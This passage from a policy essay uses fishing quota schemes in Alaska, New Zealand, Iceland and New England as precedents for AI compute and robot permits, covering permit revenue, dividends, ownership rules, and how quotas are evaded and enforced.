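Giving compute permits to existing users would create a similar windfall, probably a much bigger one. Suppose a government capped compute at 10 million H100-equivalents, and scarcity pushed the rental price of a chip to $2 an hour when it cost owners $1.20, including a normal return. Each chip running all year would earn about $7,000 above that cost, so the permits together would be worth about $70 billion a year.

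If buyers wanted a 10% return and trusted the cap to last, Grainger and Costello's formula would value the permits at $770 billion. If they saw a 20% chance each year that the government would scrap the cap, the value would fall to about $257 billion. If the five American companies that owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 received the same share of the permits, their permits would be worth about $547 billion in the first case and $182 billion in the second. These companies would also become the main opponents of any later decision to charge for permits or loosen the cap.

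If the government sold the permits from the start, bidders would pay roughly what they expected the permits to earn, and the $70 billion a year would go to the public. One-year permits would also keep anyone from holding a valuable asset that a future government would have to devalue. Short fishing rights weaken the owner's reason to protect the fish stock, but compute has no equivalent stock. Companies would still want some assurance about future permits before building a data centre that takes years to pay for itself.

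### Can permits pay for Plan A's dividend?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A sells its permits, and its Citizen's Dividend depends on the price they sell for. At $200,000 each, permits for all 80 million robots allowed in 2032 would raise $16 trillion, more than the $12 trillion needed to pay every American adult $45,000.

However, the government might only sell permits for new robots. If the number of robots can grow fourfold each year, 60 million of the 80 million robots in 2032 would be new, and their permits would raise $12 trillion. That is just enough for the dividend, but the plan gives citizens only the "majority" of the fees. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the American government would also send about 4 billion adults abroad an average of $1,200 a year each, costing another $4.8 trillion. Compute permits could raise that much if 3.75 billion new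 H100-equivalents each needed a permit costing about $1,300.

A buyer would pay $200,000 for a permit only if the robot earned that much above its costs. If a robot lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, it has to earn about $53,000 a year above the cost of its construction, power and repairs. That is plausible for a machine that works day and night in place of two or three people, at least while employers would otherwise be paying people to do the work.

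The dividend then grows to $1 million per adult in 2035. The next table assumes that the fourfold growth continues and that robot permits pay for everything.

| | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots allowed | 80 million | 5.1 billion |
| Permits for new robots | 60 million | 3.8 billion |
| Dividend per adult | $45,000 | $1 million |
| Total cost of the dividend | $12 trillion | $270 trillion |
| Permit price needed | about $200,000 | about $70,000 |

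The government could still pay the full dividend if the permit price fell by almost two-thirds, but the price could fall by only about a quarter of 1% for each 1% increase in the number of robots. If it fell as fast as the number of robots rose, revenue would stay at $12 trillion and the dividend at $45,000. Among the four fishing boats, raising the limit by 30% halved the price and reduced the quotas' total value. The full dividend depends on robot permits holding their price much better than that, which they may do because more compute and better AI would make each robot more useful.

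The figures in Astral Codex Ten would be harder to meet. The dividend rises 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If the number of permits can at most quadruple each year, it can grow only 16-fold in that time, so the price of each permit would have to rise about fourfold for permit revenue to keep pace.

The dividend also can't exceed the economy's output. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put growth at about 85% a year by 2032–33. Three years at that rate would make the economy 6.3 times as large, while the dividend would become 22 times as large. For the dividend to take half of American output in 2035, output in 2032 would have to be about $85 trillion, nearly three times what it is now. If output in 2032 were $43 trillion, the 2035 dividend would take all of that year's output. This test is rough, because the plan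 adjusts its dollar amounts for steep falls in prices and may not measure growth in the same way.

Selling permits once also makes the revenue depend on growth. If the United States and China froze the number of robots because something had gone wrong, there would be no new permits to sell and so no dividend, just when people might need it most. Leasing permits by the year would solve this but would bring in less at first. At $53,000 a robot, 80 million leases would raise about $4.2 trillion in 2032, or less than $16,000 per adult.

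The policy analyst Séb Krier objected that Plan A would create "state-administered scarcity rents" and that the whole $1 million a year supposedly came from permit revenue. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the growth forecast had already been explained at length and that Krier had not engaged with it. Its answer on the economics defends the forecast but does not explain why permits would stay expensive.

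Another part of the plan helps their case, though. AI companies would have to publish their research, so they could no longer earn large profits from secret algorithms. Companies with equally good software would bid up the price of permits, and the government would receive money that AI companies would otherwise have kept.

### Taxes on compute, tokens and capital

A government could also tax AI without limiting it. Growiec and colleagues compare the main options using a model in which production needs both hardware, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can do. Neither is much use without the other. If AI can do all the thinking, software becomes plentiful because anyone with the hardware can copy it. Hardware then becomes scarce, and its owners receive most of the income.

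A simple version of their production function shows how far this could go. Let K be the amount of physical capital and S the amount of thinking, and let output be

Y = 2KS ÷ (K + S).

If capital (K) and thinking (S) are each paid for what they add to output, capital receives S ÷ (K + S) of all income. Its share is half when there is as much thinking as capital, and 90% when there is nine times as much.

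This is why Growiec and colleagues expect little in the long run from a tax on using tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If AI did all the thinking, a 20% token tax would collect 10% of all income in the first case and only 2% in the second. At first, however, the tax might reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, because a few people own most of the AI companies. But those companies could lower their reported prices to avoid the tax, much as an Icelandic plant can pay its own boats less for cod.

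A tax on compute or robots would target the scarce part directly. Growiec and colleagues treat Plan A's permits as equivalent to such a tax combined with a basic income, but think permits would be harder to evade because companies would have to buy them before building anything. With a tax, the government sets the price and companies decide how much to build, while with permits the government sets the amount and the market decides the price. Someone who wants a cap for safety would therefore prefer permits, and someone who mainly wants steady revenue might prefer the tax.

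Neither changes who owns the machines. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits, and to move capital abroad if other countries don't tax it too. A tax on electricity would be easier to administer, since meters already record its use. They suggest that consumption taxes could work during the transition, but less well once AI itself uses much of what the economy produces.

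Some current proposals would change ordinary taxes instead. OpenAI's April 2026 blueprint would shift taxes from wages to capital and suggests a tax on automated labour, according to Fortune (2026). The investor Vinod Khosla wants to tax capital gains at the same rate as wages and exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. Taxes like these would recover part of a windfall even where a government had given permits or quota away. An American who received quota free and sold it for $5 million would owe about $1 million at the current top federal rate on long-term capital gains (20%), or $1.85 million at the top rate on wages (37%).

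## Can ownership be spread widely and stay spread?

Fees and taxes share out money earned from quota that someone else owns. Several governments have gone further and tried to spread fishing rights widely and keep them spread. Where they banned or tightly limited sales, the intended owners have mostly kept their rights. But those owners often lease the rights to large companies, and then argue about the people who manage the money.

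The table compares four of these schemes. Iwi are Māori tribes.

| Scheme | Who holds the right | Can they sell it? | Who decides how to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's Community Development Quota | Six non-profit groups, for 65 villages | No, but they can lease out each year's catch | Boards with members from the villages |
| Māori settlement quota | Iwi organisations and companies they own jointly | Only within the Māori settlement bodies, with members' approval | Tribal trustees and company directors |
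| Alaska's community quota entities | Non-profits for small villages on the Gulf of Alaska | Only for a few purposes, but they can lease it to residents | The village's non-profit |
| Iceland's coastal season | Nobody; a boat owner gets a permit for the summer | No | The government |

### Alaska's village groups

The Community Development Quota (CDQ) programme began in 1992. About 26,000 people live in its villages, which qualified partly because they had little fishing industry of their own. Federal law fixes each group's percentage of the catch.

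In *Community Development Quota (CDQ) Program*, Fanning and Deakin (2025), who both run CDQ groups, gave Alaskan legislators the groups' own figures. The six groups spend $80–100 million a year on local wages, community benefits and other local costs, or roughly $3,100 to $3,800 per resident. They own more than $1 billion in assets, including stakes in 62 vessels, so the villages now have a larger share of the Bering Sea fisheries than the original 10%. The programme supports about 1,400 jobs in the region, which pay nearly $20 million in total, or about $14,000 each, so many are probably seasonal.

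The groups have disagreed most about whether to support village fishing or spread the money more evenly. The Coastal Villages Region Fund, which represents 20 villages, at first chose to support fishing. In 2011 it paid $5.3 million to local fishermen and fish-plant workers. Just over 1,000 of its 9,300 residents received an average of about $5,000, whereas an equal split would have given every resident $570. By 2016 the fish-buying business was losing $6–7 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Bering Sea Fishing Group Grapples With How To Invest Pollock Profits* (2023). The board's chair said that seven villages had made money and the other 13 had got scraps.

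The board closed the plants, including one that had cost $32.4 million and opened only in 2009. It now pays for repair shops in 18 villages and 30% of the price of equipment such as boat motors and snowmobiles. The mayor of one village told reporters that many families there could not hunt and fish for food without the subsidy. The former manager of the village's salmon plant said people were losing hope. In 2015, the year before the closures, the group's chief executive earned $846,261.

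Lyons, Carothers and Coleman interviewed residents of four Bering Sea communities in 2017 for *Alaska's Community Development Quota Program* (2019). In Mekoryuk, an island village of about 200 people, around 20 boats fished for halibut until Coastal Villages, the group holding the quota, shut the plant there. The group then leased out the halibut quota and split the income among all 20 member villages. Some residents had borrowed from the group to buy boats, and still owed the money after losing the fishing income that was supposed to repay it. Residents said the board kept removing the village's representatives for demanding that the plant reopen, and that as many as seven people had held the seat in five years. The researchers heard only one side because head office told local staff not to speak to them.

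St. Paul, an island of about 500 people, has done much better. It is the only village with a CDQ group to itself, and the group's office is on the island. Fishermen vote each year on the rules for their halibut season, which limit each boat to about 10% of the catch. Between 2007 and 2017 the group put $23.7 million into local programmes and infrastructure, or about $4,300 per resident a year. Many residents valued the fishing itself as much as the income, and one told the researchers, "We have to be able to fish, because that's who we are."

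St. Paul also has far more quota per person. In the early 2010s Coastal Villages complained that, per person, St. Paul's group received four times as much pollock as its own members and 40 times as much halibut, according to Alaska Dispatch's *Alaska fish fight over community development riches turns nasty*. It wanted Congress to divide the quota by population, which would have brought it at least $10 million a year. The other five groups objected, and the split Congress fixed in 2006 stayed in place. A later study commissioned by one of the groups found that the two groups serving the poorest villages had nearly 70% of the people and about 40% of the quota (Saving Seafood (2018)). On those figures, the other four groups had about three and a half times as much quota per resident.

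The state of Alaska used to approve the groups' plans every year and could cut the quota of a badly run group. The groups lobbied against these powers, which ended in 2006. The state now reviews the groups once a decade. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Community Development Quota (CDQ) Program*, the state concluded in 2023 that all six had maintained or improved their performance between 2011 and 2020, a period that includes the closure in Mekoryuk. Mekoryuk cannot leave its group without an act of Congress.

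### Quota held by Māori tribes

Māori own about 33% of New Zealand's quota by volume and 47% by value, according to NZ Story, a government marketing agency. *Mana Moana*, a university textbook, puts the share at about a third but warns that estimates vary with the date and method. Some of this is settlement quota from the 1989 and 1992 deals, and some belongs to companies that Māori have bought. A 2004 law divided settlement quota among the iwi by population and length of coastline. An iwi can sell its share only to another iwi or one of the joint settlement bodies, and only if 75% of its voting members agree.

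Only about 8% of iwi fished their own quota and 10% processed their own fish, according to research on the Māori marine economy. One iwi, Tūhoe, says it leases out its annual entitlement as a deliberately passive investment. Dividing the quota among 58 iwi encouraged leasing, because an iwi with a few tonnes each of a dozen species cannot keep a boat busy.

Owners who pool their quota can get a better price. In 2019, 36 iwi agreed to give their annual entitlements to Sealord, which Māori half own. The deal covered about 60% of the deepwater quota held by iwi and would return more than 80% of the profits to them, according to Sealord (2019). This differs from leasing to the highest bidder because iwi also own part of the company that catches the fish.

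But a tribal member has little direct say over that company. Te Ohu Kaimoana (2020), the settlement's central trustee, described the structure to a new fisheries minister. The iwi formed ten regional clusters, and each cluster chose one member of an 11-person body, which appointed the trustee's directors. Those directors appointed the directors of Moana New Zealand, which holds the stake in Sealord. A member who disliked how Sealord fished would have had to persuade people at five levels.

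Members also disagree about who benefits. Researchers for the Sustainable Seas National Science Challenge, a New Zealand research programme, described tensions between iwi organisations and the communities they represent, and suggested dedicating quota to particular communities. The programme's *Indigenising the blue economy* summarises a 2024 paper by Matthew Rout, John Reid and colleagues, who wanted more support for small fishing businesses and easier trading of settlement quota. These aims could conflict. Easier trading would let an iwi combine scattered parcels into enough fish for a boat, but it could also let a rich iwi buy out a poor one.

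The ban on outside sales did not stop the government from reducing iwi shares. When New Zealand cut catches in 1986, some owners gave up tonnage in return for a promise of free quota later. In 1990 the government switched from fixed tonnages to percentages, so it could no longer issue new quota when a limit rose. It kept the promise by taking shares from the other owners. Suppose a limit falls from 1,000 tonnes to 300 and then recovers to 500. If owners with old promises are due 200 tonnes, they receive the whole increase. An iwi that had 10% still has 30 tonnes, but this is now only 6% of the limit.

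In the iwi's case, *Te Ohu Kai Moana Trustee Ltd v The Attorney-General* (Boldt, 2025), the High Court judge called the rule "random and irrational in its effect". He declared that the government had breached the 1992 settlement by taking the quota without making up the loss.

### Two schemes for small boats

Villages on the Gulf of Alaska got no quota of their own when the halibut programme began, and many of their residents sold the shares they had received as individuals. From 2004 the government let more than 40 small villages form non-profits, called community quota entities, to buy halibut and sablefish quota and lease it to residents. By 2010 only one of these non-profits, for the village of Old Harbor on Kodiak Island, had bought any quota.

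The villages had no quota or savings to start with, and banks had little to lend against. Officials also restricted which quota they could buy, partly to protect individual fishermen from competing bids. Even with a loan, the price was hard to pay. If quota costs $30 a pound, a resident pays $2.40 a pound to lease it for the year, and the bank charges 8%, the interest takes all $2.40 and leaves the village nothing for repaying the loan or paying staff. If the catch limit then falls by a quarter, the lease brings in only $1.80 for the same quota and the village loses money. Spreading ownership after quota has become valuable requires someone to pay for it.

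Iceland reopened part of its fishery without giving anyone a quota share. Since 2009, owners of small boats have been able to fish with hand lines from May to August. The owner generally has to be on board, and can sell the fish but cannot sell or lease the right to catch it. Each boat may land up to about three-quarters of a tonne of cod a day. At first the government set a monthly limit for each of four regions, and boats in the busiest region sometimes caught the month's limit in about a week. In 2018 the government gave each boat 12 fishing days a month instead.

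The total catch is still limited, to roughly 10,000–12,000 tonnes of cod in recent years, and more than 700 boats take part. If they all caught their daily maximum, they would land about 6,300 tonnes a month, or 25,000 over the season. Officials closed the season in July every year from 2022 to 2025. The daily limit prevents a race for bigger boats, but owners still have a reason to fish every day they can early in the summer, even in poor weather, because the season may close before August.

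The season does keep access widely spread. Nobody can collect many permits and lease them out. An average boat catches about 15 tonnes, worth some 6.8 million krónur ($54,000) before costs, at 450 krónur a kilo. Owners of ordinary quota object that the fish come out of a total they would otherwise share.

### Does the ban on selling matter?

These schemes and the earlier cases of concentration suggest that freely saleable shares move towards whoever will pay most. Shares that can't be sold stay with their holders, though the holders often lease them out. In Unalaska, a busy Alaskan port outside the CDQ programme, many members of the local Aleut tribe received individual halibut quota in the 1990s. By 2017 they had sold most of it, and residents thought only four or five of them still fished commercially. One said it was hard to fit fishing around a full-time job, in holidays and at weekends.

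Growiec and colleagues write that under universal basic capital, citizens' stakes must not be transferable, or people must not be able to accumulate them, because otherwise the effect on income inequality would "collapse". They state this in one sentence without deriving it, and it needs some qualification.

Suppose a stake pays $2,000 a year and is worth $40,000 because investors want a 5% return. Someone who sells it for $40,000 and buys other assets with the same return still gets $2,000 a year. Inequality rises when people sell for too little or spend what they receive. A person who sells at price p and invests a fraction s of the money keeps a yearly income of

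s × p × 5%.

If p is $24,000 and s is one half, that is $600 instead of $2,000. Sales can also add up quickly. If 5% of the remaining holders sell each year, first owners still hold 36% of the original stakes after 20 years. If 10% sell each year, they hold 12%.

Post-Soviet Russia is a warning that widely spread ownership may not last. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay by RadicalxChange, a group that works on new forms of ownership, recalls that the government gave the public vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, and that well-placed buyers soon acquired the shares cheaply. The essay concludes that the public's stake in AI should be held by a collective body that cannot easily sell it. But Russians were selling vouchers for companies that few of them could value, after a year in which consumer prices had risen more than twentyfold. Americans with shares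 in a listed fund could easily check its price, so they would be less likely to sell too cheaply, though many might still sell and spend the money.

Alaska Native corporations are a better precedent for unsaleable stakes held by individuals. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims partly by giving about 80,000 people shares in these new corporations, and banned sales for 20 years. Before the ban ended, Congress extended it but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The shares have stayed largely in Native families. However, people born after the settlement generally received shares only by inheritance or gift, unless their corporation voted to issue more. A grandchild in a large family might therefore own a fraction of what an only child does. Universal basic capital would have the same problem unless each stake ended at death and every newborn received a new one.

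A ban on selling also hurts owners. Someone with the same stake, which pays $2,000 a year, might owe $10,000 on a credit card at 20% interest, and the interest would take the whole payment. If she could sell a quarter of the stake to clear the debt, she would give up $500 a year and save $2,000. The ban costs her $1,500 a year, and it does the most harm to people who are poor or in trouble. It would also stop someone from using the stake as a deposit on a house or to start a business. Such rules can be expensive for a whole industry too, as the restrictions on trading Alaskan halibut quota were.

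A government could let people sell a few years of income from their stake but never the stake itself, much as an iwi leases out its annual entitlement and keeps the quota. At a 5% return, two years of payments would bring in about $3,700. The rule would also have to cover loans, since someone who pledges every future payment to a lender has effectively sold the stake. Epoch AI points out that American law already stops people from borrowing against their Social Security pensions.

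Besides income, political power is a reason to restrict sales. Epoch AI suggests that concentrated ownership of robots and other capital could give a few people too much political power, which would harm everyone else. Someone deciding whether to sell has little reason to consider that harm, because one more sale hardly changes it. This is a reason to limit sales even by people who would get a fair price and invest the money wisely, but it applies mainly to the power that comes with a stake, so a citizen could sell some of the income and keep the vote.

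### Income, use and votes

Under the fishing schemes, a villager in Alaska may get money from quota, a chance to fish it, or a vote for the people who manage it. These three rights can go to different people, but plans for AI often combine them.

A right to income is the easiest to spread. It could come from personal stakes or from a public fund. Bernie Sanders's bill would create such a fund by taxing large AI developers once, in stock, to move half their equity into it, and the fund would pay every American a dividend. Nobody could sell a share of the fund, but politicians could cut the payments. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, so each person got $1,022 instead of about $2,050, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on a yearly decision by the legislature. Personal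 stakes would be harder to cut because the companies would pay their owners directly, though a government could still tax those payments.

For most people, a right to use compute would probably become a right to income. Only about one iwi in twelve fishes its own quota, even though an iwi's share of the fish is far larger than any citizen's share of compute would be. In the earlier example, each American got about 26 hours of one chip's time a year. That is far too little to train a large model, so most people would sell their hours to companies that could combine millions of shares. If only a few large developers were buying, they could keep the price low. People could bargain together, as the 36 iwi did with Sealord, or pool their hours for something they cared about, such as the cancer research Altman mentioned.

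Another problem with a common pool of compute, such as a public cluster, is that experienced companies could take most of the capacity unless each user had a fixed allowance. Something similar has happened with halibut in the Bering Sea. Savoonga, a village where crews haul lines by hand, shares its CDQ halibut with Nome, a larger town with bigger boats and hydraulic winches. To help Savoonga, a rule makes Nome's boats start about two weeks later. In 2016, fewer than five Nome boats still took about 42,000 pounds, compared with Savoonga's 23,000.

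The case for use rights is stronger where people value doing the work themselves, as in St. Paul. University researchers or small developers might want compute for that reason. Reserving them an allowance they could not resell would suit them better than giving everyone equal hours.

The right to vote matters most to someone worried about what AI does, and it is the hardest right to make effective. RadicalxChange reports a concern that a public paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it. The CDQ groups offer evidence on both sides. In 2015 and 2016, St. Paul's group left some of its sole quota uncaught because boats fishing for sole also kill halibut, which mattered more to the islanders. But the groups as a whole earn most of their fishing revenue from pollock, and pollock boats accidentally catch some of the salmon that villagers rely on for food. A group that owns pollock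 boats has a financial reason to tolerate this, whatever its members think.

A public fund with half the equity of every leading AI developer would have a similar conflict. Its income would grow if the companies moved faster, while its members would share the risks. Its managers would also have a large say over several competing companies, so a scheme to spread ownership could concentrate control. RadicalxChange proposes a public trust that would own the most capable models and license approved operators to run them. Each operator would name a price for its licence, pay a percentage of that price every year, and have to sell the licence to any approved buyer who offered the full price. With a 5% fee, a company that named $10 billion would pay $500 million a year. Naming $5 billion would halve the fee but let a rival take the licence for half as much. RadicalxChange concedes that the highest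 bidder may be the company that pushes a model hardest for revenue, which is a serious weakness.

Whoever votes on the public's behalf would need closer supervision than the CDQ groups get. Members could have the right to see the accounts, remove directors, and approve decisions such as selling a large stake. Mekoryuk's residents had little such control and could not leave their CDQ group. If several funds held the shares instead of one, each citizen could move their stake and their vote to another fund every year, without needing a majority vote or an act of Congress.

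## How were quotas policed and evaded?

A quota limits the catch only if someone counts the fish. Some fishermen have avoided the count by landing fish without reporting them, or by reporting one species as another. Others throw small fish overboard to save their quota for bigger ones that sell for more, which is called high-grading. Most discarded fish die, so a fleet can kill far more than the total allowable catch (TAC) while its records show it within the limit.

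### Why crews throw fish away

Quota makes small fish expensive to land relative to their price. Kristofferson and Rickertsen (2005), in *High-Grading in a Quota-Regulated Fishery*, studied more than 116,000 sales of cod at Iceland's fish auctions between September 1998 and May 2001. Cod under 2 kilos sold for about 106 krónur a kilo, and cod over 3.5 kilos for about 151. Quota cost about 105 krónur a kilo for either size, so the price of small cod barely covered it.

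In their model, a crew with room in the hold throws a fish back if

quota price + landing cost > fish price + cost of discarding,

all measured per kilo. The cost of discarding is mainly the risk of a fine, and it rises as the crew discards more. If landing costs 10 krónur a kilo, the crew loses 9 krónur on each kilo of small cod it brings in. It will discard small cod until the risk from one more kilo outweighs that loss.

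Once the hold is full, the quota price no longer affects whether to discard small cod, because the boat lands the same weight either way. The average kilo from boats using nets was worth about 146 krónur, so replacing a kilo of small cod with an average one gained about 40 krónur, before accounting for fuel and the risk of a fine. Crews can therefore have a reason to high-grade, or discard less valuable fish to make room for better ones, even without quotas.

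Crews do not record illegal discards, so Kristofferson and Rickertsen inferred them from the landings. They estimated how the mix of sizes changed with prices, then calculated what boats would have landed if quota had been free and every size had sold for the same price. Nobody would gain by high-grading under those conditions, so a shortage of small cod in the real landings, compared with the calculated ones, suggests discarding. They estimated that net boats discarded fish equal to 4.7% of their landings, and longliners 2.7%. Iceland's Marine Research Institute had estimated 3% and 1% by comparing the lengths of fish caught and fish landed. Net boats caught few small cod, but probably threw back seven or eight of every ten.

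In a 2005 draft, Kristofersson and Rickertsen concluded that Iceland's ban on discarding had dealt with the problem. Discards were small, but the ban applied throughout the period, so the study cannot show what crews would have done without it. The draft also found that a higher quota price led net boats to discard more. The published version, *Highgrading in Quota-Regulated Fisheries* (2007), found no evidence of this.

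Iceland also gives crews less reason to cheat. They can land a limited amount of undersized fish without using quota, and can shift some quota between species and years. Discarding still continues, according to *Exploring the effects of discarding using the Atlantis ecosystem model*.

### New Zealand's missing fish

In New Zealand, the dispute was about far larger amounts. *Reconstruction of marine fisheries catches for New Zealand (1950-2010)*, a 2016 study led by Glenn Simmons of the University of Auckland, estimated the true catch at 38.1 million tonnes, 2.7 times what the government had reported to the FAO. After the quota system began in 1986, the ratio was 2.1. Most of the difference was fish that commercial boats had discarded or landed without reporting. The team used official records, earlier studies and more than 300 interviews with people who knew the industry.

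The government's reply, the Ministry for Primary Industries' *How many fish in the sea is the proper measure*, said that interviews invite bias, that the team had not explained how it converted them into tonnages, and that the FAO asks countries to report only landings, not estimates of unreported fish. The last point is fair, since a country can follow the FAO's rules and still report much less than its boats kill.

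The ministry also argued that the number of fish in the sea matters more than the catch. In the Science Media Centre's *NZ Fisheries catch under-reported*, the marine scientist Steve Dawson answered that scientists need catch figures to estimate the number of fish, and that officials set most New Zealand limits from catch and fishing effort alone. Matthew Dunn, a fisheries scientist, noted that if boats had really caught more than twice the reported amount for decades, there must have been more fish than anyone thought, and the limits could be higher.

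Government observers recorded a discard rate of 6.6% in offshore fisheries from 1991 to 2013, compared with the reconstruction's minimum of 20–50%. The observers' figure may be too low, because they watched only 20–25% of the fishing and crews may behave better with an observer on board. The reconstruction's figure may be too high, because people who agree to talk about dumping may have seen the worst of it. Dunn thought under-reporting in the deep-sea fisheries had been severe in the 1980s but had largely ended by the mid-1990s.

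Cameras provided evidence that did not rely on observers or memories. In November 2012 the ministry put them on six boats to study how often nets caught dolphins, and the footage showed five of the six crews discarding quota fish. The ministry prosecuted nobody. It later commissioned a review from the lawyer Michael Heron. *Independent Review of MPI/MFish Prosecution Decisions* (Heron, 2016) found that officials had improperly considered the embarrassment a prosecution might cause the ministry. Six boats are too few to estimate how much fish the country lost, but crews who discarded fish in front of a camera do not seem to have expected punishment.

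Heron also found the rules confusing. A crew must throw back a 20-centimetre snapper, which is below the legal size, but must land a 20-centimetre gurnard, which has no minimum size. If the boat's owner has no quota for the gurnard, he must obtain some or pay a charge. A crew that dumps the gurnard risks a fine of up to NZ$250,000.

### Carlos Rafael's two sets of records

Carlos Rafael, who owned one of America's largest fishing fleets, in New Bedford, Massachusetts, evaded quotas by recording cod, sole and other species with tight limits as haddock or another species with plenty of quota. He misreported about 783,000 pounds of fish between 2012 and January 2016, according to *Owner of One of the Nation's Largest Commercial Fishing Businesses Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts).

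If quota costs $1.50 a pound for cod and 5 cents for haddock, an owner who lands 10,000 pounds of cod and reports it as haddock saves $14,500. Officials would normally catch this by comparing the boat's report with the buyer's. Carlos Rafael owned 32 boats and Carlos Seafood, the dealer that bought their catch, so he controlled both reports. The dealer sold much of the fish to a New York wholesaler for duffel bags of cash.

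The fraud also hurt other fishermen. Rafael did not have to buy cod quota, which lowered the price for anyone selling it, the economist Geret DePiper explained on a NOAA Fisheries podcast. Cheaper quota gave other crews less reason to avoid catching cod, which was depleted.

Undercover agents caught Rafael after routine checks had failed to stop him. In 2015 he announced that he was selling the business, and tax agents posing as Russian gangsters offered to buy it. He explained the scheme to them over 15 hours of recordings. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison in 2017. NOAA Fisheries' *Details of the Settlement of the Government's Civil Case Against Carlos Rafael* reports that he paid a further $3 million in 2019, accepted a lifetime ban from commercial fishing and had to sell his boats and permits, but could keep the proceeds. The 12 boats that Blue Harvest bought in 2020 had been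 his.

Rafael was probably not the only one misreporting catches. A Coast Guard analysis found evidence of misreporting on more than 350 New England trips from 2011 to 2015, by boats from several sectors, according to Saving Seafood. The analysis put the misreported catch at up to 2.5 million pounds, about three times what Rafael admitted.

DePiper and Jorge Holzer have since developed a way to look for such fraud using prices. In *Food and fraud* (2024), they reason that an honest company lands more haddock when its price rises. A cheat's reported haddock is partly cod, so it responds less to the price of haddock. They found this pattern in New England sales data. Officials could use the method to choose whom to investigate, but it would not prove that any particular company had cheated.

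A simpler defence is to have someone with no stake in the sale weigh the fish. *Review of the Fisheries Act 1996 and Regulations*, a submission to the New Zealand government, reports that in Iceland independent weighmasters check landings and officials publish the results the same day, whereas in New Zealand the buyer weighs the fish. New England required independent checks at the dock when its sector programme began, but dropped them within a few years because of the cost.

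### When cheating pays

Economists usually start from a simple condition. Someone who cares only about money will cheat if

G > p × q × F,

where G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance that officials detect it, q is the chance that a detected case leads to a penalty, and F is the amount the offender then pays.

King and Sutinen (2010), in *Rational noncompliance and the liquidation of Northeast groundfish resources*, estimated these numbers for New England in 2007, before quota sectors. A mid-sized trawler could earn an extra $5,500 a trip by fishing illegally. The chance of detection was 32.5%, and 33.1% of detected cases led to a penalty. The average penalty was $20,455, but offenders settled for 53% of it, or about $10,840. The expected cost was therefore

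0.325 × 0.331 × $10,840 ≈ $1,166,

which left a profit of about $4,334 a trip. To remove the profit, officials would have had to collect about $51,000 from each offender they penalised, or raise the chance of a penalty from 11% to about 51%.

The true incentive to cheat may have been even stronger. *Blue Water Crime* (Kuperan and Sutinen, 1998) puts the typical chance of detection in fisheries below 1%. If it were 1%, and every detected case led to a penalty, the fine would have to exceed $550,000 to outweigh a $5,500 gain. Courts will not impose fines so far out of proportion to the offence.

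Yet Kuperan and Sutinen also report that 50–90% of fishermen normally obey the rules. Many say they want to do the right thing, and they are more willing to obey rules they consider fair. But of the 318 Malaysian fishermen in their own survey, about 75% admitted fishing in a coastal zone where it was banned.

*New England Fisheries Enforcement* (Lenfest Ocean Program, 2009), which summarises King and Sutinen's work, reports that norms of compliance were weakening in New England. Many fishermen thought their catch limits were arbitrary. The illegal share of the catch had grown from 6–14% in the 1980s to 12–24%, and a small group of habitual offenders took most of the illegal catch. King and Sutinen therefore recommended severe penalties for that group, including the loss of all fishing rights, and milder ones for occasional offenders, because punishing everyone harshly can make the rules seem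 unfair.

### Observers, cameras and drones

Governments can raise the chance of detection by watching more boats, and the main systems differ in how much they cover and who pays.

| System | Coverage | Cost and who pays | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England observers, 2012–15 | About a quarter of trips | About $700 a day at sea, mostly paid by the federal government | Little check on fish once they were ashore |
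| British Columbia groundfish | Every trip and every landing | Mostly boat owners | Discards count against quota |
| New Zealand cameras | Up to 300 inshore boats | About NZ$68 million, mostly from taxpayers | Reported discards rose by 46% |
| Icelandic drones | Boats near the coast, when officials choose to fly | The government | Officials saw about 40% of the boats they watched discarding fish |

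British Columbia has the most complete monitoring system. Its bottom trawlers began carrying observers on every trip in 1996, and since 2006 boats using hooks or traps have carried cameras or an observer. Independent checkers also count the fish at the dock. Reviewers watch about a tenth of the video, chosen at random, and compare it with the skipper's log. If the two differ too much, the reviewers watch more at the owner's expense.

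Checking a random tenth of hauls works because the skipper does not know which hauls will be checked. If he falsifies the log for n hauls, the chance that reviewers miss every one is 0.9ⁿ, which is 90% for one false entry, 35% for ten and 4% for thirty. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a skipper who cheats habitually than one who cheats once.

In New Zealand, crews reported more discards and nearly seven times as many dolphin captures after their boats got cameras. If they were discarding as much as before, their earlier reports had missed at least 31% of their discards. In Iceland, officials began using drones in 2021 and found far more illegal discarding than in earlier years. This is consistent with the estimates for cod, because the total discarded can be a small percentage of the catch even if a large proportion of boats discard fish.

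New Zealand's cameras led to a dispute over who may see the footage. The fisheries minister, Shane Jones, wanted to exempt the footage from the country's freedom of information law. Boat owners worried that activists would publish clips out of context and that strangers could watch crews at work. Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026) says that tens of thousands of people made submissions against the wider bill, and that in June the government put it off until after the election. *Why fisheries policy is such a hot issue this election* (MacManus, 2026) describes how, by October, the prime minister's own party was promising stricter protection for fish.

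The privacy concern is reasonable, but if only the ministry holds the evidence, it can decide to do nothing with it. The public did not learn what the 2012 cameras had shown until 2016, when a broadcaster obtained the ministry's reports. The ministry accepted Heron's findings and released about 15 hours of the video, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Report released*. One compromise would be to let an independent auditor see all the evidence and publish the results for each boat.

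### How officials could count compute

A compute cap would need similar checks. Officials would have to know how many chips exist, who has them, where they are and what they are doing, and no single tool would show all of this.

| Tool | What it shows | How ready it is | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip | Easy to build, but no government keeps a complete one | Chips already sold, and resales |
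| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has built optional software | Who is using the chip |
| Power meters and satellite images | The size of a data centre | In use | What the chips are doing |
| Inspections | Whether the chips match the records | Routine for some exports, but no AI treaty provides for them | Too few inspectors |
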